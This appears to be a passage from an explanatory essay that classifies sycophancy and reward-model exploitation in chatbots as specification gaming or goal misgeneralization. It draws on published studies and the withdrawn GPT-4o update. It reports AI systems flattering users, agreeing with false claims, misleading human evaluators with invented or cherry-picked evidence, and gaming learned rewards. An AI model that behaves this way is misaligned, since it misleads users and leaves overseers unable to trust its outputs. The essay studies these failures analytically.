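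Selection could hardly have made humans value genetic fitness itself, because it can only favour differences that exist in a population, and none of our early ancestors had a concept of genetic fitness to value. This weakens the analogy for systems that can learn what their designers want. A language model can learn about its developers' aims from text during training, so training could in principle strengthen a tendency to act on them. The human case provides little evidence about whether it does.

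*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that better evidence now exists, because researchers can study how AI systems behave outside their training data. It compares relying on evolution to estimating the casualties of a current war from the average of past wars, despite having direct reports from the front. The essay still accepts the weak conclusion that selecting for something can produce a creature with other goals. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more than this. They call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. One commenter on the essay points out that the underlying argument doesn't need evolution, since it is only that good results in training don't show what a system will do elsewhere.

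### What evidence would bear on the case?

Early humans couldn't have pursued fitness deliberately, but many people now understand it. If human desires were a rough attempt at fitness, limited only by ignorance, people who learned the biology should start trying to have as many descendants as possible. *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives several signs that they don't. Sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling.

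This is good evidence that people aren't trying to maximize fitness, but weaker evidence that they don't care about it at all. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that most people want there to be future people like themselves, and suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left less time for the work that led to industry and a much larger population. A commenter replied that nobody could measure such an effect, whereas birth rates are easy to measure and are far above chance and far below the maximum. The commenter thought that calling this "aligned" or "misaligned" was a matter of interpretation, but would probably call an AI system "inner misaligned" if it had the same relation to its training signal. The author conceded that the point about industry was the most speculative in the essay.

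Birth rates alone don't show whether people have few children because they want few or because something stops them from having more. Surveys could help by comparing the number of children people want with the number they have. A large shortfall would suggest that obstacles such as housing costs or poor planning explain part of the decline. If people have as many children as they want, the low number reflects their goals. To test the effect of knowledge more precisely, researchers could compare people with similar incomes and opportunities and check whether those who study evolution donate to sperm or egg banks more often.

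In the case of sweeteners, it is unclear whether sweetness is an innate reward or a learned predictor of energy. Singh and colleagues note that learned rewards lose their appeal unless the innate reward they predict continues to follow them. Researchers could therefore raise animals on ordinary food and then offer them a sweet taste that never comes with energy. If the animals kept working for it indefinitely, sweetness would be a reward in its own right, and consuming sweeteners would be gaming it. If they lost interest, their initial attraction would look more like a learned expectation that had misgeneralized.

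Simulations could test the claim about selection. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit slightly altered copies of their parents' reward functions, learn from them during their lives, and die of hunger or old age. An experimenter could let such a population evolve with ordinary food, then add a food that triggers the evolved reward but contains no energy. If the agents ate it and starved, the same run would show both agents gaming their inherited reward and a goal trained by selection misgeneralizing. Letting the population keep evolving would then show how quickly selection corrects the reward once the energy-free food is part of training.

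## Is sycophancy the gaming of raters or a misgeneralized goal?

Chatbot training leaves records, some of them public, whereas nobody can go back and inspect the conditions that shaped human desires. When a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests, researchers can therefore check what raters rewarded. The records suggest that sycophancy has more than one cause and so needs more than one label.

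A typical chatbot has three stages of training. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Finally, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model that predicts people's choices between answers, as in the story of the superhuman hacker.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose a user claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot agrees. There are at least three possible explanations:

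- *Rewarded agreement:* raters preferred answers that agreed with mistaken users, and the chatbot does what they rewarded.
- *Agreement as a proxy:* raters rewarded good answers. Users are right about most things, so good answers usually agreed with them, and the chatbot learned to agree.
- *Approval as a goal:* the chatbot learned to aim for approval, and agreeing is one way to get it.

The hypotheses' predictions differ most when raters would clearly mark agreement down. Suppose a user claims that 7 × 8 is 54. If the chatbot does what raters rewarded, it should correct the user, because few raters would have rewarded agreement with this mistake. If it learned to agree, it should accept 54, though low scores would have removed this habit unless obvious mistakes were rare in training. If its goal is approval, it should correct the user as long as it can predict the rater's reaction.

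| Hypothesis | Response to "7 × 8 = 54" | Objective-based rule | Generalization-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded agreement | Corrects it | Gaming | Gaming |
| Agreement as a proxy | Agrees | Misgeneralization | Misgeneralization |
| Approval as a goal | Corrects it | Gaming where flattery would win approval | Depends on whether bad answers won approval in training |

The sum can't distinguish a chatbot that wants approval from one that does what raters rewarded. One could instead change the judge, for example by telling the chatbot that an examiner who dislikes flattery will mark its answer. A chatbot that wants approval should become blunter, even if training never included such an examiner. But an obedient chatbot might also become blunter because it treats the remark as an instruction, so bluntness alone wouldn't show that a chatbot wants approval. The evidence would be stronger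 if the chatbot also sought approval in ways unrelated to agreement, such as hiding its own mistakes.

Researchers already mix the labels for this kind of system. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a model it trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Anthropic calls this reward hacking but also says the model internalized a misaligned objective.

### What did raters prefer?

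*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and they often gave up correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

To find out whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice from these features. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, but raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the chance that a rater would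 prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. The statistical model estimates one average effect for agreement, so it doesn't show whether raters liked agreement with users who were *wrong*.

In a second experiment, which covered only mistaken users, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates how much the reward model favors agreement, because the sycophantic answer included arguments and the bare correction didn't. The reward model usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers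 also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no reason to feel flattered by a sycophantic answer. They also had no internet access or other way to check facts. When they chose a sycophantic answer, they had probably found a false argument convincing. A rater can therefore reward sycophancy because the answer is pleasing or because it is misleading, and these explanations need different evidence.

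Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the link between preference and validity more directly. They used an automated grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority human label on 92 percent of 299 examples. They applied it to three datasets: HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers play the part of the user; Chatbot Arena, in which real users vote on answers; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user minus the share in which it agreed less.

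| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

If raters had rewarded only good answers, the numbers in the bottom row should all be clearly negative. Chatbot Arena best fits the hypothesis that raters rewarded agreement itself, since its voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid. The HH-RLHF raters favoured agreement much less when the claim was invalid than when it was valid, which makes the proxy hypothesis more plausible for a chatbot trained on their choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains many valid claims, raters may reward agreement for the right reason and still teach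 a chatbot a general link between agreement and reward.

The preference for agreement also changed with the stakes, rising from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena but falling from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Two chatbots could therefore be sycophantic in the same way, yet one could be a case of specification gaming and the other of goal misgeneralization, because they learned from different people.

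### How training amplifies a small preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how training can enlarge a gap of a few points, which could help explain why a chatbot agrees most of the time. When the user states a false belief in a prompt, we can divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user.

1. A common type of reward model assumes that raters prefer answer y₁ to answer y₀ with probability P = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₀)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If this fits the raters' choices, the difference in reward equals the log-odds of the preference, log(P/(1 − P)).
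2. Let y₁ be an agreeing answer and y₀ a correcting one. The average of the log-odds over all such pairs is then the gap Δ between the average reward for agreement and the average reward for correction.
3. Training raises the reward but penalizes the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer y by e^(βr(y)) and rescales, where a higher β means stronger training.

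If p is the share of agreeing answers before training, the change for small β is approximately

change in p ≈ β · p(1 − p) · Δ

Agreement becomes more common if Δ is positive and less common if it is negative. For stronger training, the exact condition compares the averages of e^(βr) in the two groups, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest.

Suppose raters prefer agreement in 55 percent of comparisons, whichever two answers they see. The gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the chatbot agreed with the false belief 30 percent of the time before training, it will do so 34 percent of the time at β = 1, 54 percent at β = 5 and 76 percent at β = 10, although the raters' preference stays the same. But if the chatbot was almost certain of the truth and agreed only 0.1 percent of the time, β = 10 raises this to only 0.7 percent.

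The gap can be negative even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, because strong preferences count for more. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99 percent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds of preferring agreement is about −0.28, and training makes agreement less common.

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in public reward models. For each question with a false suggestion from the user, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The team then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where agreement had the higher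 average score and less sycophantic on the others.

Sharma and colleagues also got mixed results. Claude 2 matched its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. But when the team used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. The picks were less sycophantic when the team added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored. The reward model seems to have been able to recognize truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggest.

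Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from the raters' preferences and not from a failure of reward modelling. This conclusion follows partly from their assumptions. They assume that the raters' preferences are known for every prompt and that the reward model can fit each prompt separately, so the model never has to generalize and cannot learn a proxy. A real reward model learns from a limited sample. It may score agreement with a false claim highly because raters did so, or because it learned to reward agreement from cases in which users were right. The derivation shows that rewarding agreement is enough to produce a lot of sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much sycophancy comes from a proxy.

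### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product fits rewarded agreement well. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

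OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and this signal sometimes favoured sycophancy. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. If the chatbot had learned the wrong goal from good ratings, these users should have rated it poorly. Instead, its behaviour appealed to the same kind of judge that had helped train it, so its sycophancy is specification gaming under both sorting rules. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response.

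However, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that removed only the ratings. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that attempts to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. That sounds more like a proxy, since a chatbot could learn from examples of well-deserved support to be supportive of everything.

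### Sycophancy without human ratings

If raters were the main cause, sycophancy should be rare before anyone collects ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and suspected that pretraining and instruction tuning had contributed. They also note that reinforcement learning didn't remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model had strongly discouraged it.

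Yang (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at every major checkpoint of their training. Most of the sycophancy had appeared by the end of instruction tuning. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine model-test combinations, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

Earlier results conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models, but that the researcher nostalgebraist could not reproduce this in OpenAI's pretrained models. It also cites Wei and colleagues, who saw sycophancy increase with instruction tuning, and a study of 17 models that found alignment training amplified it.

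Yang's result is strong evidence that rewarding agreement was not the main cause of sycophancy in those three models. It may not apply to a product like ChatGPT, whose developer also trained it on ratings from its users.

Sycophancy learned in pretraining or instruction tuning can't be a way of gaming raters, because there were no ratings yet. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what people write, and people often agree with each other, so it may reward agreeable continuations directly. Instruction tuning fits the proxy hypothesis better. If most of the example answers agree with users who are right, a chatbot could learn to agree whether or not the user is right. Researchers could check this in open datasets by counting how many users are wrong and how many of the answers correct them.

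Automated judges can encourage sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote one set of scoring rules for an AI judge that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, and another that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained under the first set agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained under the second. The judge rewarded the behaviour, so this is specification gaming without a human rater. But the team had picked values likely to have this effect, and when values were picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

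The same team also tested 14 finished models on 3,298 messages designed to invite sycophancy. Placing a profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different user also increased agreement, whereas a long analytical text slightly reduced it. The profile's effect is weak evidence that the models pursue approval. A profile does help to predict what a user would like to hear, but a model that had learned to agree whenever a conversation feels personal would show the same pattern.

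### Raters who are fooled

A system can also win approval by making bad work look good. In a 2017 project by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, people watched short videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips in which it did better at grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved this behavior during training, so it is specification gaming. The team fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

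Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. They distinguish three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether people approve of it, and the automatic score that stands in for people's approval during training. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, which evaluators had three minutes to judge. In the other, it wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to judge. The training score for a program depended only on the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

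Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often, with the rate rising from 41.0 to 65.1 percent in one version of the story task. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The training score came from an automatic judge rather than these evaluators, so the models' skill at earning high scores carried over to persuading people.

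The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment with this result as its example of goal misspecification, and the CoinRun agent as its example of goal misgeneralization.

It is doubtful how far the result applies to ordinary training. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the reward models in the story task were never given the story. The answering model was given only the beginning. In 86 to 88 percent of cases this didn't contain enough information to answer, so the model could do little except guess and argue persuasively. In one version of the experiment, the critics gave both models the full story and also switched to a newer answering model that reasoned first. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.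 They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they don't doubt that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

The critique affects how common we should expect this failure to be, but not how we should classify it. A reward model without access to the story has to score answers by how convincing they sound, so it rewards convincing falsehoods. In the corrected version, true answers received higher rewards, and the model learned to give them.

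### Does an honest error count as wrong feedback?

Raters who are fooled may be doing their best, but this makes no difference under the generalization-based rule. The designers wanted real understanding and true answers, and the feedback favoured something else. Even if the raters followed their instructions perfectly by choosing whatever looked best in the time they had, the feedback was still wrong, because those instructions poorly expressed what the designers wanted.

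Under the objective-based rule, the label depends on how one describes the reward, as it did with the merge button. A convincing falsehood is gaming if the reward is the verdict raters actually give, and misgeneralization if it is the verdict they *would* give with unlimited time and reference materials. For feedback a system has already received, the actual verdict is the better choice, because only that verdict shaped the system.

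Under the root-cause rule, the kind of error matters more than the number. Say raters misjudge 5 answers in 100. If these errors are random, a chatbot can't learn to exploit them, so they are unlikely to be the main cause of its sycophancy. If raters always overlook the same sort of mistake, the chatbot can learn to make it. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues about an engineer's errors likewise applies to errors that the system can learn to predict. Having several raters check each answer doesn't always catch such mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, so they can agree and all be wrong.

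If training contains only easy questions, raters may never make the mistakes they would make on hard ones. On a hard topic, the chatbot might later defend a false claim that the same raters would have believed. This case is like that of Ben's maze agent, and the two sorting rules disagree about it in the same way.

### A verdict for each kind of sycophancy

| Kind of sycophancy | Best label | Evidence that would change it |
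|---|---|---|
| Flattery that users reward with their own ratings, as in the GPT-4o update | Specification gaming | The flattery remains after retraining without the ratings |
| Persuasive defence of a false claim that raters couldn't check | Specification gaming | Training contained no questions that were too hard for the raters |
| Agreement with mistakes that raters would easily catch | Goal misgeneralization | Raters had in fact approved such answers |
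| Agreement learned from good example answers, before any ratings | Goal misgeneralization | Many of the examples agree with mistaken users |
| Seeking approval by whatever means work | Open | Tests that change the judge, combined with records of the feedback |

Some common behaviour is hard to place in the table. When Claude 1.3 apologized for correct answers, it may have learned that users who object are usually right, which would be a proxy. But raters may also have preferred a polite apology to an argument. The published results include raters' average preference for agreement, but not their choices in this situation.

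An experiment could test whether sycophancy comes from raters rewarding agreement or from the model learning a proxy. Developers would remove every comparison in which raters preferred agreement with a false claim, retrain the reward model and the chatbot from the same starting point, and compare the result with the original. Any drop in sycophancy would be due to the wrong feedback. If sycophancy stayed the same and was no higher than before RLHF, it would come from earlier stages of training. If training on the remaining, correct comparisons still increased agreement with mistaken users, that increase would be goal misgeneralization.

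## When a policy exploits a learned reward model, which of the two has failed?

During RLHF, a chatbot's rewards come mostly from a reward model rather than directly from people. If the chatbot learns to write answers that score well but people dislike, both networks have failed. The reward model has misgeneralized from people's choices, and the chatbot has gamed the reward model. The failure as a whole counts as gaming if the reward model is part of the specification, and as misgeneralization if it is part of the learned system.

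### From human judgements to a policy

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe RLHF as a chain of three steps: people compare answers, a reward model r learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on r's scores. In the second step, the reward model learns by reducing a pairwise loss. For a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

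loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same score, 0.13 if the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. It depends only on pairs that somebody compared, so the scores of all other answers depend on how the network generalizes.

### A reward model that counts words

Suppose a chatbot answers history questions, and answers with more relevant facts are better. The training comparisons use answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, which contain 2, 4 and 6 relevant facts. Raters always choose the answer with more facts, so every label is correct. A reward of one point per fact and a reward of one point per 50 words give all these answers the same scores, so they have the same loss. Say the reward model learns to count words.

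The developers then use best-of-n selection. They sample n answers from the policy and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. About 1 percent of the policy's answers are 800-word rambles with a single relevant fact, and the training comparisons included none of these. The other 99 percent are like the answers in training, split equally among the three lengths. A ramble scores 16 points and an ordinary answer at most 6, so the developers end up with a ramble whenever the sample contains one.

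| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance of picking a ramble | Average score | Average number of relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 15% | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 64 | 47% | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| 256 | 92% | 15.2 | 1.4 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of a few answers improves quality, because length predicts quality well among ordinary answers. Choosing from 256 answers gives a much worse result than no selection, even though the score keeps rising.

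The reward model has misgeneralized under both sorting rules. The feedback it was trained on was correct but consistent with two ways of scoring, and the raters it imitates would reject the rambling answers. The selected answers count as gaming because they score highly on the objective the developers used. If the developers had instead trained the policy with reinforcement learning, it would have received high rewards for rambling, much as the boat did for circling in the lagoon.

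The root-cause rule's answer depends on how far back we trace the cause. The policy would ramble because its rewards were wrong, but the rewards would be wrong because of the reward model's inductive biases.

### If some of the labels were wrong

Now suppose the training data also contained 1,000 comparisons between a ramble and a 300-word answer, and hurried raters chose the ramble in 600 of them. The score difference that best fits these labels is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points in favour of the ramble. A reward model that learned this difference would have imitated the raters correctly. A policy that rambled as a result would be exploiting the raters' mistakes, which is specification gaming whether or not we count the reward model as part of the specification.

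But the reward model in the example puts the ramble 10 points ahead, which could still happen if these 1,000 comparisons were a tiny part of its data. The wrong labels would then explain why a ramble scores higher, but not why the gap is so large. And if raters had chosen the ramble in only 400 of the 1,000 comparisons, the labels would favour the ordinary answer by 0.4 points. The reward model's preference for rambles would then come from its own generalization, even though 400 labels would still be wrong.

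A case counts as specification gaming only if the labels, taken together, favoured the bad behaviour, as they apparently did in some cases of sycophancy. Some labels can be wrong without the whole set favouring that behaviour.

### Accurate reward models and bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of failure in three simulated robot tasks. The robot had to reach a target with its arm, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a program used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of attempts, and a network learned a reward from these labels. The team then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

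| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward's score for the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

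The last two rows show that the learned reward was at fault, because it scored the less successful policy higher in every task. If reinforcement learning had simply failed to find good behaviour, the learned reward would have scored the successful policy higher.

In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front during training. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast because speed had correlated slightly with reward in the training data.

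Tien and colleagues also flipped 10 percent of the labels at random. The learned rewards still predicted new comparisons well, but the policies trained on them did much worse. Random labeling errors seem to make a reward model more likely to rely on the wrong features.

In another test, the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, although the labels depended on it. The policy trained with this reward model brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.3 percent when the reward model could observe everything relevant. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 percent of the time without observing the food. This failure is closer to a specification error, because the designers left information about the food out of the reward model's inputs.

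### How much optimization is too much?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimizes a learned one. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. The gold model's preferences defined the true reward, so none of its labels were wrong.

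To measure optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score was close to

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the method, the reward model and its data. α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces that improvement. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

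Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimization against them did less damage. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Some of the shortfall comes from random error in the learned reward rather than from misgeneralization. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise makes up a quarter of the total variance. Each extra point of learned reward then brings only 0.75 points of true reward on average. This kind of error slows the improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the eventual fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They give the example of a reward model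 that learns from its training data that longer answers are always better, and they had observed very long answers in other experiments.

Fresh labels should help with such unfamiliar answers. If developers split the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model on new labels in each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd · log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which the team did not test.

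Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much more labels help. In their simplified mathematical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. With few labels, a higher limit on K therefore adds little and risks overoptimization. In their experiments, the peak gold score followed √log M closely as M rose from 600 to 300,000, although √log M itself grows by only 40 percent over that range. The pattern also held approximately when random noise changed 33.6 percent of the labels. This doesn't contradict Tien and colleagues, because the formula describes how the gain grows with more data, and noise can still make the gain smaller. Aouad and colleagues only selected or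 reweighted existing answers, so they have yet to test the result on human preferences or a trained policy.

### What do current reward models respond to?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard benchmark. For each school maths question, they prepared a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer almost three times as long. An older model favoured long answers, as in the history example. Several newer ones favoured short answers and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had used curated data to remove the preference for length, and this seems to have overcorrected it.

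The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with one, their accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average.

To reduce such biases, Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to a feature such as length, and removed it. This worked for length, uncertainty and the order of answers, but they consider sycophancy and a preference for certain models' writing styles too complex for this method. They contrast biases that come from simple spurious correlations, which earlier work called misgeneralization, with more complex ones that result from misspecification. The labels still need to be checked, because raters who really did prefer long answers could also produce a simple length direction, and the reward model would then have learned from them correctly.

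*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a reward model can learn a false cue. When researchers planted a meaningless prefix in the training data, a standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points on familiar kinds of data and by 5.8 points on unfamiliar ones. But correcting one cue may not be enough. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on several correlated cues, so a policy that can no longer gain reward from length may become more sycophantic or confident in tone instead.

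### The taxonomy of Casper and colleagues

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF by where they arise. Five of their categories matter here, and the history chatbot could suffer from any of them:

| Category | What goes wrong | In the history chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor human feedback | Raters make mistakes, lack information or have the wrong aims | Hurried raters choose rambles |
| Misspecified reward model | One reward function can't represent what people want | Some readers want detail and others want brevity |
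| Reward misgeneralization | The reward model learns a poor proxy from correct labels | The reward model counts words |
| Reward hacking | Optimization exploits an imperfect reward model | Selection or training favours rambles |
| Policy misgeneralization | The policy learns a wrong goal from correct rewards | Every training question needed a long answer, so the policy also writes 300 words when someone asks for a date |

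Casper and colleagues discuss reward misgeneralization and reward hacking together because imperfect reward models lead to hacking. Reward misgeneralization is one possible cause of hacking, and poor feedback is another, so the same failure can often involve both misgeneralization and hacking.

A reward model can also misgeneralize without causing harm. In an experiment from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward gave distorted values after researchers added a second goal to a small grid world, but a policy trained on that reward still did well.

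### How to locate the fault

Developers who find a bad answer should first score it with the reward model they used in training. If the score is low, the policy isn't exploiting that reward model, and policy misgeneralization is more likely. If the score is high, they need to find out why.

Researchers can ask people to relabel the exploited answers. In the history example, raters would compare the rambling answers with ordinary ones under the original instructions, without knowing the scores. If they reject the rambling answers, the reward model has failed to predict their judgement. If they prefer them, the problem lies with the raters or their instructions, and a second group with more time and access to references can check whether the raters were fooled.

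Automated judges can do some of this work. For *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), two experts checked chatbot answers for signs of reward hacking, such as redundancy and excessive caution, and settled disagreements by discussion. GPT-4's verdicts matched theirs 97.5 percent of the time. But *Reward Bias Substitution* lists a preference for long answers among the known biases of AI judges, so an AI judge could make the same mistake it is supposed to detect.

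Relabelling shows what raters think now, but diagnosing the failure also requires knowing what they rewarded in training. As with InstructGPT's shoplifting answer, developers should search the original comparisons for similar answers. If there are none, the feedback was underspecified. If raters mostly chose such answers, the feedback was wrong. If raters mostly rejected them, the labels correctly specified what raters wanted, but the reward model failed to learn it, perhaps because there were too few of those labels.

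A correlation between length and preference does not by itself show that labels were wrong. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that predict labels. In one part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, length and formatting were the main predictors of which answers people rejected. A reward model could therefore learn these features as a proxy, but the labels may still be correct, as they all are in the history example, where length predicts every one. The informative comparisons are those in which the longer answer is worse.

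Reasons are even harder to recover, because a label records which answer someone preferred but not why. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google language model that followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The reward model had a separate weight for each kind of behaviour, and the weight on sycophancy came out positive even though the principles discourage it. When a bias is already in the labels like this, a reward model that learns it has not misgeneralized.

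Another test is to freeze the reward model and train new policies on it from different random starts. If several find the same loophole, the original policy's exploit was not due to chance. If none do, the exploit may have depended on that policy's starting point or on chance.

Training a new policy on a finished reward model can also reveal faults that did not show up with the first policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot together with a reward model. When they gave the robot more training between rounds of labelling, it performed better, but new robots trained on the finished reward model performed worse. They suspect that the labelled comparisons then consisted mostly of good runs, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements of a beginner.

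In a game with two rooms, some new agents also did much worse than the originals, because the reward model gave falsely high rewards in the room the original agents rarely visited. Averaging five reward networks prevented these failures but made little difference to the original agents' performance.

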